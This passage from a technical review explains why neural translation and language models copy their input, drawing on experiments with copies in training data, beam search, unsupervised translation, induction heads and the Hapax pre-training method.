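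Exact search on real models gives similar results. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable reply of LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, to each of 1,000 instructions. For 70.7% of the instructions, the most probable reply was empty. An empty reply, like a copy, is a single output competing with many valid ones. The other replies often repeated the prompt. These results support the argument but do not show that copies in the training data were the cause, since nobody controlled how many there were.

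Greedy decoding can also amplify copying one word at a time, because it copies whenever the copied word is even slightly more probable than a rewording. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, found a pattern consistent with this in news summarisation. On CNN/DailyMail, where many reference summaries borrow heavily from the article, their models never became as original as the references. Low-overlap summaries became more probable during training, but high-overlap ones remained clearly more probable. On XSum, which has very few high-overlap summaries, one model reached the references' level of originality after 10% of its training. However, all the models started from pre-trained ones that already copied heavily, and fine-tuning reduced this copying rather than creating it.

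### How a copy locks in

Language models produce one token at a time, so a copy has to begin with one copied token. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the output is a copy after each further token that matches the input. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) explains, for models trained on synthetic languages, that the predictor with the lowest loss weighs each possible source of the text by how well it fits the tokens so far. Bayes' rule is therefore reasonable to use here, where the two possible sources are a copy and a genuine translation.

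Let the prior probability of a copy be ε. In a copy, every token matches the next token of the input. In a genuine translation, each token matches with probability a. After k matches in a row:

P(copy | k matches) = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)a^k)

With ε = 1% and a = 2%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and every match multiplies them by 50.

| Matching tokens so far | Probability of being in a copy | Probability that the next token also matches |
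|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 35% |
| 2 | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first copied token is improbable, but by the third the model is almost certain to continue copying. This prediction fits the training data, in which three matching tokens nearly always meant a copy. This lock-in doesn't raise the total amount of copying under sampling, which stays at 1%. It matters when something other than the model's own probabilities supplies the first copied tokens, such as a search procedure or a user who writes the opening words.

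Beam search is one such procedure. In a perfectly fitted model, the opening of the copy always has a probability of at least ε. The probabilities of all possible openings of a given length sum to 1, so at ε = 1% no more than 99 others can be as probable, and a beam that keeps 100 partial outputs will never drop the copy. The copy can stay at about 1% while each genuine translation loses probability with every choice of wording, until the copy is the most probable output in the beam. Greedy decoding usually avoids the copy because it discards the copy's improbable first token. Beams of intermediate width keep the copy for some sentences, and wider ones keep it for more.

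Lock-in should be slower when the input and output share a language, because good answers often match the input even when they aren't copies. If a is 30%, the probability of being in a copy is only 27% after three matches and 81% after five. Some matches give no evidence of copying. For example, once an answer contains "the North", the next word will be "Sea" whether or not the model is copying.

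A similar effect occurs when a model repeats its own output. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that the repeated tokens became more probable over ten cycles of a loop.

### Copying in unsupervised translation

So far, the copies have been in the data from the start. In unsupervised translation, a model can produce them itself. This method trains a translation system without any translated sentences, which is useful for languages that have few. The model translates a German sentence into English, then treats its own English output as the input and learns to reproduce the German original. This step is called back-translation. The loss measures only how well the model recovers the original:

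L = −log P(x | ŷ)

Here x is the German sentence and ŷ is whatever the model produced as its translation, which need not be in English. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, point out that any rule giving each sentence a distinct code would let the model recover x perfectly. Copying is the simplest such rule for a model that uses one vocabulary for both languages. If ŷ is a copy of x, the model can recover x by copying again. Translation is harder and may lose information needed to recover x.

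Each copied back-translation also becomes a training pair with identical input and output, which makes further copying more likely, so ε grows during training. Many systems also train the model to restore sentences whose words have been shuffled or deleted. Most of the correct output is already in the input, and Kim and colleagues say this exercise encourages copying too.

They tested the idea on a toy problem with two "languages", one written in lowercase letters and the other in the same letters in uppercase. The model could recover the input perfectly by either copying each letter or changing its case. When both forms of a letter began training with the same internal representation, the model learned to change the case in all ten trials. When they began with separate representations, it did so in only two of ten. The loss reached zero in every trial, so a perfect score did not show whether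 the model had learned the intended case change or the copying shortcut. The starting representations influenced which one it learned.

In *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023) observed the same shortcut with real languages. On a small set of image captions, the back-translation loss fell quickly while the copying ratio rose to a high plateau. The finished systems copied 83% to 89% of their words. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty when the first output token seemed to belong to the wrong language. For English to German, the copying ratio dropped from 87% to 12%. BLEU, a translation score from 0 to 100 based on n-grams shared with a reference, rose from 0.2 to 28. Correcting one token changed most of the output, as expected from lock-in.

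The shortcut is not inevitable. On much larger news datasets, the same kind of system without the penalty had a copying ratio of 18% for English and German, but 68% for English and Gujarati. The penalty reduced the Gujarati figure only to 52%. Copying was most frequent where translation was hardest to learn because the languages were distant and text was scarce.

### Assumptions and predictions

The single-copy and lock-in arguments assume that the model fits its training data well, that copies are exact and occur at random, and that no genuine output is much more common than the rest. Real models depart from all of these assumptions. When Ott and colleagues sampled from models trained with a known share of copies, exact copies were too rare at low shares and too common at high ones. The total was correct only when they included partial copies. The models had spread some of the copy's probability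 over similar outputs, which makes a search less likely to select any one of them.

Chatbots depart further from the theory because reinforcement learning trains them to earn high ratings rather than to match the proportions in a dataset. This can concentrate probability on a few replies. Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, and 18 of the replies began with "Upon". A rare copy is unlikely to be more probable than one of these common replies. Chatbots also usually sample their answers, so the loss and lock-in arguments apply to them more directly than the single-copy argument does.

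The theory makes several predictions that experiments can check:

- Adding copies to the training data should increase copying. Under sampling, the increase should roughly match the share of copies added, while under a wide beam search it should be much larger.
- Search should copy more often on inputs that have many good outputs, such as long sentences and open-ended requests.
- The first copied token should be improbable and the following ones nearly certain, most clearly when the input and output are in different languages.
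- A model should copy less if the loss stops rewarding it for correct tokens that already occur in the input.
- Models trained on data with more overlap should copy more, and this should do the most harm on tasks where the right output shares few words with the input.
- Training examples in which copying gives the wrong answer should weaken the habit.

The theory does not predict whether a model that stops copying the question will give the right answer or invent a false one.

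## Experiments that put copies into the training data

If copies in the training data cause input copying, adding copies to clean data should increase it. Two research groups tested this on machine translation in 2018, and both found large effects. Translation suits the test because output that repeats the source sentence is almost always a mistake, so researchers don't have to judge whether the shared words belong there.

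One group trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time, and the other trained convolutional networks, which process it in overlapping windows. Their results are the clearest causal evidence on input copying, but transformers have since replaced both designs, so claims about current language models need separate evidence.

### How copies get into translation data

Developers collect much of their translation data by crawling multilingual websites and pairing sentences across languages. Site owners often translate only part of the text, so menus and copyright notices may be the same in different versions.

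Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, hand-sorted 200 sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a raw German-English web crawl. Only 23% were acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other; in 20%, both were in the same language; and 4% were untranslated, with identical source and target. Standard research datasets were cleaner but still contained copies. Using their 50% overlap rule, Ott and colleagues found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs were copies in the English-German and English-French data of WMT'14, a widely used translation benchmark.

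Khayrallah and Koehn added raw web text from ParaCrawl to a clean corpus of equal size. The BLEU score of a phrase-based translation system, an older design that assembles sentences from stored translations of short phrases, rose from 24.0 to 25.2, while that of a neural system fell from 27.2 to 17.3. To find out which kind of noise caused the drop, they created each kind separately and added it to the clean corpus.

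### What BLEU measures

BLEU compares a system's translations with reference translations by people. It computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for runs of one, two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. An n-gram can match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. B lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula.

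Suppose the reference is "The moon causes the tides in the North Sea" and the output has "drives" instead of "causes". The output then matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 two-word runs, 4 of 7 three-word runs and 3 of 6 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU score of 66. An untranslated German version, "Der Mond verursacht die Gezeiten in der Nordsee", shares only the word "in" with the reference and scores 0.

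BLEU is a crude measure of the quality of a single sentence because a good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the reference. In one French example from Ott and colleagues, a valid translation scored low because it used a synonym of a different gender, which changed the endings of the words that agreed with it. When a system starts copying its input, its BLEU score falls by far more than such differences in wording can explain.

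### Adding German copies to a clean corpus

Khayrallah and Koehn's clean corpus held about 83 million tokens per language, drawn from European Parliament proceedings, news commentary and EU press releases. They made copies by using German sentences from this corpus as their own "translations". They added the copied pairs in amounts equal to 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the clean corpus, trained both kinds of system on each mixture, and tested the resulting systems on news articles.

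They also ran a control, in which they copied English sentences instead. The table gives the BLEU scores for translation from German to English.

| Copies added, relative to clean corpus | Approximate share of all pairs | Neural, German copies | Phrase-based, German copies | Neural, English copies | Phrase-based, English copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
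| 5% | 5% | 17.6 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| 10% | 9% | 11.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 17% | 5.6 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 23.6 |
| 50% | 33% | 3.2 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

When about one in every 21 training pairs was a German copy, the neural system's score fell by 9.6 points. If anything, this understates the damage, because the researchers kept the four versions from each training run that did best on a clean development set.

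The outputs confirm that copying was the cause. With 20% copies added, 60% of the neural system's outputs were identical to the German source, although copies made up only about 17% of its training pairs. Partial copying was also common. With 10% added, 57% of the outputs needed fewer edits to match the source than to match the reference. The phrase-based systems returned at most one exact copy.

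Khayrallah and Koehn do not explain why the phrase-based system held up so well. One plausible reason is that developers tune the weights of its components on clean translations after collecting the phrases, so the system can rely less on a bad source of phrases. The neural system had no comparable step.

The neural systems' scores on the development set first rose during training and then fell. Khayrallah and Koehn interpret this as overfitting to the copies. Under the theory, the scores may instead have fallen because the models learned the true proportion of copies in their data. Copies then became the most probable single outputs for many sentences, and the search returned them.

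### Why the English copies did so little harm

The English copies lowered scores by at most 0.5 points, even when they made up half of the training pairs, so exact copying in the data is not harmful in itself. The German copies did damage because they paired German input, the kind the model would later have to translate, with the wrong output.

The two sets of copies also differ in output language. German copies train the model to write German, whereas English copies train it to write English, as the task requires. The control therefore does not rule out that any target in the wrong language would have been as harmful, but another of Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments suggests that it would not. They added German-French pairs until there were as many as German-English ones, so that half of the targets were in French. The neural system's score fell by only 2.2 points, and 6.7% of its outputs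 were in French.

That comparison also has a weakness, because the French pairs came from a different collection of texts. Khayrallah and Koehn think this helped the system keep them apart from the test sentences. The copied pairs came from the clean corpus, so their subject matter gave no such clue. Copies in real web data may be easier to separate, for example when most of them are menu items, and might then do less damage than planted ones.

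Mismatched sentences were also much less harmful than copies. Adding as many randomly paired sentences as there were clean pairs lowered the neural system's score by 1.9 points. This fits the single-copy argument, since the random wrong targets are all different, so none of them gains much probability.

### Small shares of copies and wide searches

Five percent is a high share of copies for a standard dataset. Ott and colleagues studied smaller shares and varied the beam width (the number of partial translations the search keeps). They started with about 270,000 English-German pairs from news commentary, which contained no copies, and replaced randomly chosen German targets with their English sources.

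When copies made up 1% of the training data, the BLEU score at a beam width of 20 was 3.3 points lower than without copies. With 10% copies, the score fell by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding). These results match the theoretical prediction that copies do more harm under a wider search.

Copies that were already in the data had a smaller but similar effect. The English-French model, trained on the ordinary WMT'14 data, produced copies at these rates:

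| Beam width | Share of outputs that were copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

The rate rises with beam width, as expected, but it is surprisingly high even with greedy decoding. Real copies are probably not scattered at random. A line of names is more likely to stay untranslated than an ordinary sentence, so for some inputs copying may be the most probable choice from the first token on. Greedy decoding should almost never produce a copy if copies were random.

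Ott and colleagues also measured how the probability of copying changes within a sentence. They fed the English-French model a copy of each source sentence as if it were the translation and recorded the probability of every token. On average, the first token's probability was low and matched the share of copies in the training data. After three tokens, the model was almost certain to continue copying. The simple calculation from Bayes' rule predicts nearly the same pattern.

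The discovery was partly accidental. The researchers plotted the probability of sampled translations against their BLEU scores and noticed a cluster of near-perfect copies of an English sentence, with extremely high probability and extremely low scores. This plot is still a useful check on a model, because outputs that are both very probable and very bad suggest a systematic fault in the data.

### Filtering the data and blocking copies

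Ott and colleagues tried two remedies on a larger English-German dataset of 5.9 million pairs. First, they filtered the training data. They trained a model on the clean news commentary, scored every pair in the full dataset with it, and removed the pairs that scored badly, which left about 4 million. Second, they blocked copies during translation by discarding any finished candidate that overlapped with the source by 50% or more.

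Each remedy greatly reduced the loss of quality at wide beams. Using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU points better than the original system. That gain is small compared with the drops in the experiments that planted copies, partly because the original data contained few copies. The filter removed nearly a third of all pairs, far more than the copies alone, so some of its benefit may have come from removing other bad pairs. The blocking rule is better evidence about copying because it changes nothing else.

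Blocking would be hard to apply to question answering, because it would discard correct answers that restate the question, such as the shorter tides answer. Filtering has a related problem even in translation. Khayrallah and Koehn point out that identical pairs can be legitimate, such as lists of country names spelled the same in both languages, and that many nearly identical pairs are neither clearly useful nor clearly useless.

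Collecting more data helps less against copies than against noise in general. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained translation models, most of them transformers, on up to 512 million pairs. They found that random noise and a lack of filtering made learning less efficient by a roughly constant factor, which extra data could offset. But more data from the same source contains the same share of copies, so if a copy was the most probable output before, it would still be the most probable afterward.

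Their main measure, the loss on held-out text, is also a poor way to detect copy noise. If 1% of the training pairs are copies, a perfectly fitted model assigns every genuine translation 1% less probability, which raises the loss by about 0.01 nats per sentence. An increase this small can accompany a drop as large as the 3.3 points that Ott and colleagues found with the same share of copies.

### When copied data helps

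A year before these experiments, Currey, Miceli Barone and Heafield (2017), in *Copied Monolingual Data Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, had improved translation by adding copies to the training data. They wanted to train recurrent networks on text that exists in only one language. To improve translation from Turkish to English, for example, they used each English sentence as both source and target. For Turkish, about 40% of the resulting training pairs were exact copies.

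Adding copies raised scores by up to 1.2 BLEU points for Turkish and Romanian, in both directions. The comparison systems had already trained on the same sentences through back-translation, in which a second model supplies the source side. In English-to-Turkish translation, adding copies scored about one point higher than using the back-translated pairs twice, so the repetition did not explain the gain. Copies made hardly any difference for German, which had almost 6 million genuine pairs.

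Part of the benefit came from copying names correctly. Currey and colleagues counted how many of the words that should stay the same in translation appeared in the output. Adding copied data raised the share from 85.3% to 91.5% for Romanian to English. For example, the system trained without copied data changed "Peterson Institute" to "Carson Institute", while the system trained with it kept the correct name. Training on copies therefore made this kind of small fabrication less common.

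Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, compared several ways of making copies. They tried to adapt baseline English-to-French and English-to-German systems to parliamentary debates using only French or German debate text. In one version, they labeled every copied source word with its language to distinguish the French "resume" from the English one. These labeled copies improved translation of the debates more than plain copies did. For German, deleting and shuffling some of the copied source words helped further, for a total gain of about 1.6 points.

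The model in the marked experiment had learned to copy almost perfectly. Burlot and Yvon gave it French sentences it had not seen in training, with the labels, and its average loss was 0.33 when reproducing them, compared with 58.52 when translating real English sentences. The same model still translated English normally, which shows that a model can be very good at copying without copying when it should translate.

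The next table compares the neural results. "Source" means the copied text was in the language the system translated from, and "target" means the text was in the language the system translated into.

| Experiment | Language of copies | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Khayrallah and Koehn, German to English | Source | −9.6 to −24.0 |
| Ott and colleagues, English to German, 1% copies, beam width 20 | Source | −3.3 |
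| Khayrallah and Koehn, German to English | Target | 0 to −0.5 |
| Currey and colleagues, Turkish and Romanian | Target | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| Currey and colleagues, German | Target | −0.3 to +0.2 |
| Burlot and Yvon, marked copies, debates | Target | +0.1 to +1.2 |
| Burlot and Yvon, marked copies, news | Target | −0.7 to 0 |

Whether copies help or harm depends on whether the input shows that copying is called for. When a system translates from Turkish to English and all the copies are in English, the model can learn to copy English input and translate Turkish input without conflict. If the copies are in Turkish, Turkish input sometimes calls for a translation and sometimes for a copy, with nothing in the input to indicate which. The effect of copies therefore depends on their share among inputs like the one the model has to answer. That share can be close to zero even if half of the dataset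 consists of copies.

Copies also help only when they add something the model lacks. The Turkish and Romanian systems had little genuine data, and Burlot and Yvon's systems had not been trained on parliamentary debates. On news, marked copies did not help, and they made the French system slightly worse.

In ordinary question answering, the question and answer are usually in the same language, so the model has no cue as clear as a change of language. It has to infer from the request whether to quote, restate or answer. If this reasoning carries over, training examples that teach the model to repeat its input should do the least harm when their instructions clearly call for repetition.

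### Source copying in large language models

Large language models still leave source text untranslated at times, but it is much less clear that copies in their training data cause this. In one example from *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026), Qwen3 30B translated a rambling English passage containing "x amount 30 days or whatever" into Chinese and left the word "whatever" in English. When a second model tidied up the phrase before translation, the Chinese output no longer contained the English word.

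Recent studies tend to count copies together with other failures, so it is hard to tell how often models copy whole sentences. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts repeating the source as a hallucination, along with empty outputs and unexpected languages. By this measure, the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT failed on 19% of sentences from English to Chinese and 42% from English to Arabic. *TransClean* (2026) reports how often outputs contain either the wrong language or added explanations. Its highest rate, 99.7% for the larger Gemma 3 27B, is mostly due to added explanations.

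In tests by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B-IT on 20,000 randomly chosen English-Chinese translation pairs reduced its failure rate from 19% of sentences to 3.6%. This drop would be expected if examples in which copying is wrong make a model less likely to copy. However, the rate combines copying with other failures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer copies.

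Fine-tuning can also cause copying when the data contain no copies. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B on 1,024 translations in a single direction. Models trained only to translate into English did badly when asked to translate out of it. According to the paper, their outputs often just repeated the source sentence. Because every training output was in English, the model seems to have learned to write English whatever the instruction said, and repeating an English sentence is an easy way to do that.

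Zhu and colleagues also found that Llama-2 imitates other faults in its training targets. They replaced the German targets with word-by-word translations, and the model began to translate word by word into other languages too. It turned one German sentence into "The find I honestly said very annoying." Its translations were somewhat worse after only 32 faulty examples. A model this sensitive might well imitate copies, but the experiment did not include any.

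*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the French translations in its training data with unrelated sentences, and Llama-2 7B lost at most 2 BLEU points from a score of 52. This is weak evidence that copies would do as little harm. Unrelated sentences also did little harm in the 2018 experiments, where copies did severe damage. Unlike copies and word-by-word translations, unrelated sentences give the model no consistent rule to learn.

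The most detailed recent evidence comes from a pre-training experiment. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer on text in nine languages, without deliberately including any translations. At 200 points during training, they gave it five examples of translated words and asked it to translate a sixth. Wrongly copied words, either the word to be translated or words from the examples, peaked at 56% of its outputs after the model had processed between 7 and 15 billion tokens. At around 11 billion, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and copying then declined for the rest of training.

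This decline is the opposite of what happened in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment, where scores got worse as training went on. The results probably differ because Khayrallah and Koehn's translation pairs kept rewarding copies of German sentences, while ordinary multilingual text doesn't consistently reward copying a word when the context calls for its translation. Körner and colleagues also identified a small set of parameters in the model's first three layers that promoted copying. Halving these parameters reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mainly on words where copying had given the right answer.

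Source copying therefore still occurs in newer networks than those in which researchers first traced it to training data. But none of these recent experiments deliberately added copies to the training data, so they do not show how much copy noise would affect a current model. Körner and colleagues tested only single words, and their model was still far from fully trained, with a final accuracy of 32%.

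## Experiments that change how much pre-training rewards copying

Ordinary text repeats itself, so pre-training rewards copying even when no one has added faulty copies to the data. Researchers have varied this reward by choosing a pre-training task that consists mostly of copying, by leaving repeated words out of the loss, and by training on more or less repetitive text. Models copied more when training rewarded it more. However, most of these experiments measure the ability to copy, and a model with that ability may still copy only when appropriate.

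### The induction circuit

Transformers do much of their copying with induction heads, which depend on other heads in earlier layers. Suppose the text so far consists of four tokens: "North", "Sea", "tides" and "North". The circuit that Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, describe would predict "Sea" next, in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks back one position from each token and records what it finds. The model's internal representation of "Sea" now includes the fact that "North" came before it.
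2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "North" looks for a token that came right after an earlier "North". It finds "Sea" and gives it most of its attention. This step is called prefix matching.
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token it attends to, so "Sea" becomes more probable as the next token.

The circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it works just as well on nonsense. It also copies whether or not the task calls for repetition. When repetition would be wrong, other parts of the model have to outweigh the circuit, as happened late in training in Dahiya and Blondin's test with Mary and John.

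An induction head needs an earlier match, so it is better suited to continuing a copy than to starting one. In transformers, this could produce the lock-in that Ott and colleagues measured in an older kind of network.

### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and record where each head looks. Because the tokens are random, grammar and memorised facts are no help. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use this score for a head h:

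PrefixMatching(h) = (1/(s − 1)) Σ A_h(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1

A_h(p, q) is the share of head h's attention at position p that goes to position q. Position s + i holds the repeat of the i-th token, and position i + 1 holds the token that followed it the first time. With three random tokens (s = 3), the head should attend from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3. If those shares are 90% and 70%, its score is their average, 0.8.

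Fittschen and colleagues use sequences of 128 random tokens, for which chance is about 0.008, and call anything above 0.3 an induction head.

The score measures which tokens a head attends to, but a head can attend to a token without making it more probable. Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model made the repeated token *less* probable. Researchers therefore also test copying directly, by checking whether the model can complete the repeated sequence.

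### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A model can also repeat its input without repeating the exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two largely separate sets of copying heads in four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token-level heads copy the next token, and concept-level heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, its token-level heads attend to "window", while its concept-level heads attend to "ane", the last token, where models usually store the whole word's meaning.

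Feucht and colleagues distinguished token-level from concept-level heads by saving each head's output on a prompt that contained a repetition and inserting it into a run on a prompt that did not. They counted a head as token-level if the insertion made the next random token more probable. They counted a head as concept-level if the insertion made the second token of an upcoming name more probable, since the head was then probably carrying the whole name.

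They then switched off (ablated) each set by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text. Without the concept-level heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. Without the token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, because either set of heads can do it.

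With 32 token-level heads switched off, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. In one case it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and reordered the rest. Under the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for the fourth model, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

Counts of shared words detect only verbatim copying. "The water there rises and falls because its level changes" explains the tides no better than "the tides" does, but it shares far fewer words with the question. A method that suppresses token-level copying might therefore turn some copied answers into paraphrased ones, which would improve the overlap score without improving the answers. Feucht and colleagues did not test this on questions.

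### Pre-training on damaged text

The earliest of these experiments comes from translation. Around 2020, developers often started a translation system from a model trained to take a sentence with some words missing and produce the complete sentence. According to earlier work cited in Liu and colleagues' 2021 study of copying, this task requires copying about 65% of tokens, while translation requires less than 10%.

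In one experiment, researchers trained two transformers on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. One started from mBART, a multilingual model pre-trained on damaged text, and the other from random parameters. After 100 training steps, the pre-trained model copied 89% of its output words from the English source, and the other copied none. The pre-trained model then copied much less, while the other learned to copy names and numbers. By the end, the copying ratio was 10.8% for the pre-trained model and 9.3% for the other, compared with 8.5% in the human translations.

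The small remaining gap consists almost entirely of copying errors. The copying error rate was 27.6% for the pre-trained model and 17.4% for the other model. Multiplying the two measures gives the shares of all output words that were correct and incorrect copies. The table also includes the pre-trained model with a copying penalty, explained below.

| System | Copied words | Also in reference | Not in reference |
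|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 9.3% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Pre-trained | 10.8% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Pre-trained, with copying penalty | 9.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |

Pre-training left the share of correct copies almost unchanged and nearly doubled the share of wrong ones. Most of the extra copies were proper nouns. Whole-sentence copying also increased. On 3,003 test sentences, the pre-trained model produced 50 outputs that overlapped with their source by more than 50%, compared with 20 for the model without pre-training.

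Pre-training still helped overall, raising the BLEU score from 28.3 to 29.4. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of rewarding copying, because the two systems differed in training data and in settings such as batch size. The model copied nearly everything before it had seen much translation data, which is the best evidence that the copying came from pre-training. Developers now pre-train most language models to continue text rather than to restore it, so these figures do not apply directly to current chatbots.

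### The copying penalty

Liu and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining the model. At each step of translation, they multiplied the probability of every token that occurred in the source by a constant α, leaving out punctuation and the token that ends the output:

P′(y) = α · P(y) if y occurs in the source, and P(y) otherwise

The best value on their development data was 0.7. With this value, greedy decoding chooses a source word only if the model gives it at least 1.43 times the probability of the best alternative. In the one-number model from the theory section, this is the same as lowering b, the bonus for input words, by about 0.36. Under beam search, the penalty also accumulates. The total probability of a copied 20-token sentence is multiplied by 0.7 twenty times, which reduces it to less than a thousandth of its original value.

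The penalty lowered the copying error rate from 27.6% to 16.8% and the number of outputs that largely repeated their source from 50 to 20. BLEU rose only from 29.4 to 29.6, as expected when about one word in 70 changes from a wrong copy to something else.

The best value of α depends on the text. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on medical German and tested on other subjects. For text about information technology, where many terms stay the same in translation, they got the best results with α = 1.2, which *rewards* copying. A fixed penalty would be even riskier in question answering. It would make a model less likely to give "tides" as the cause of the tides, but also less likely to use "North" and "Sea" in a correct answer.

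### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues ran the most direct test in language models. Their method, Hapax, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. During pre-training, it drops a token from the loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the passage. If an article mentions "the North Sea" twice, the second "North" and the second "Sea" do not count. The model still reads them, but it gets no credit for predicting them. With U as the set of remaining positions, the loss is:

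L = −(1/|U|) Σ log P(x_t | x_<t), summed over t in U

The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hapax removed 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. Since a model might copy badly simply because it had fewer tokens to learn from, they also trained a control that dropped equally many tokens at random. At step 5,000, about a quarter of the way through training, they tested whether each model could complete a repeated sequence of random tokens:

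| Training | Accuracy at repeating random sequences | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Equally many random tokens dropped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Dropping the repeated tokens removed most of the model's ability to copy, while dropping a third of the tokens at random made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the reward for copying, rather than the amount of training, produces this ability. It also confirms the theory's prediction that a model copies less when the loss stops rewarding correct repetition.

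Hapax removes the reward for induction-style copying, but it also penalises such copying. At every position that still counts towards the loss, the correct token has never followed the preceding token before. So if the preceding token has occurred earlier, the continuation that an induction head would predict is always wrong. In terms of the slope from the theory section, c is always 0 for such a continuation, so training can only push its probability down. The experiment therefore compares rewarding this kind of copying with penalising it, and probably overstates the effect of only removing the reward.

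The Hapax model still copied to some extent. Its accuracy on random sequences was 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and 66% below by the end of training. Near-duplicates may explain part of the remaining copying, because "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with similar representations. In a stricter version, the researchers also dropped tokens that resembled an earlier continuation. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and final accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's.

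Untrained models also seem slightly predisposed to form the circuit. Inserting previous-token information from a trained model into an untrained one raised the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained model's heads from 0.076 to 0.122.

Hapax weakened the model's induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the repeated token. Its concept-level heads developed about as well as those in the ordinary model.

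Researchers tried to remove induction heads without changing how much the loss rewarded copying, but models still learned to copy. When the researchers penalised the prefix-matching pattern, models copied by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they repeatedly reset the parameters of any head that scored above 0.3, a small model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual.

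### What the Hapax model kept and lost

To see what else had changed, Şahin and colleagues gave each model five worked examples of a task and asked it to complete a sixth. In the 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense, the answer does not normally appear in the prompt. When a task has few possible answers, however, an example may contain the right one by chance, so the researchers also ran a version that excluded such examples.

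| Task | Ordinary | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks, answer may appear in examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 abstractive tasks, answer kept out of examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Changing word forms, synonyms and antonyms, answer kept out | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translating single words into English, answer kept out | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Repeating the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
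| Finding the person named in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |

The Hapax model kept its ability to infer a task from examples and produce an answer of its own. When the examples did not contain the answer, it did better than the other model on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time.

The Hapax model's overall lead of 22.1% to 15.1% needs some care, because keeping the answer out of the examples favours a model that avoids repetition. In a task with only two possible answers, it means that all five examples show the wrong one. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right label was missing, probably because it copied a label from the examples. The Hapax model rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, which suggests that it had learned a bias against copying and had been avoiding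 the right label when the prompt contained it. The word-level tasks are fairer evidence, because each model scored almost the same whether or not the answer could appear in the examples.

The Hapax model did much worse than an ordinary model when the answer had to come from the prompt. When asked to repeat the first of three words, it scored below the 33% expected from picking one at random. An ordinary model's loss is also lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, because it has more context to draw on, but this advantage disappeared in the Hapax model.

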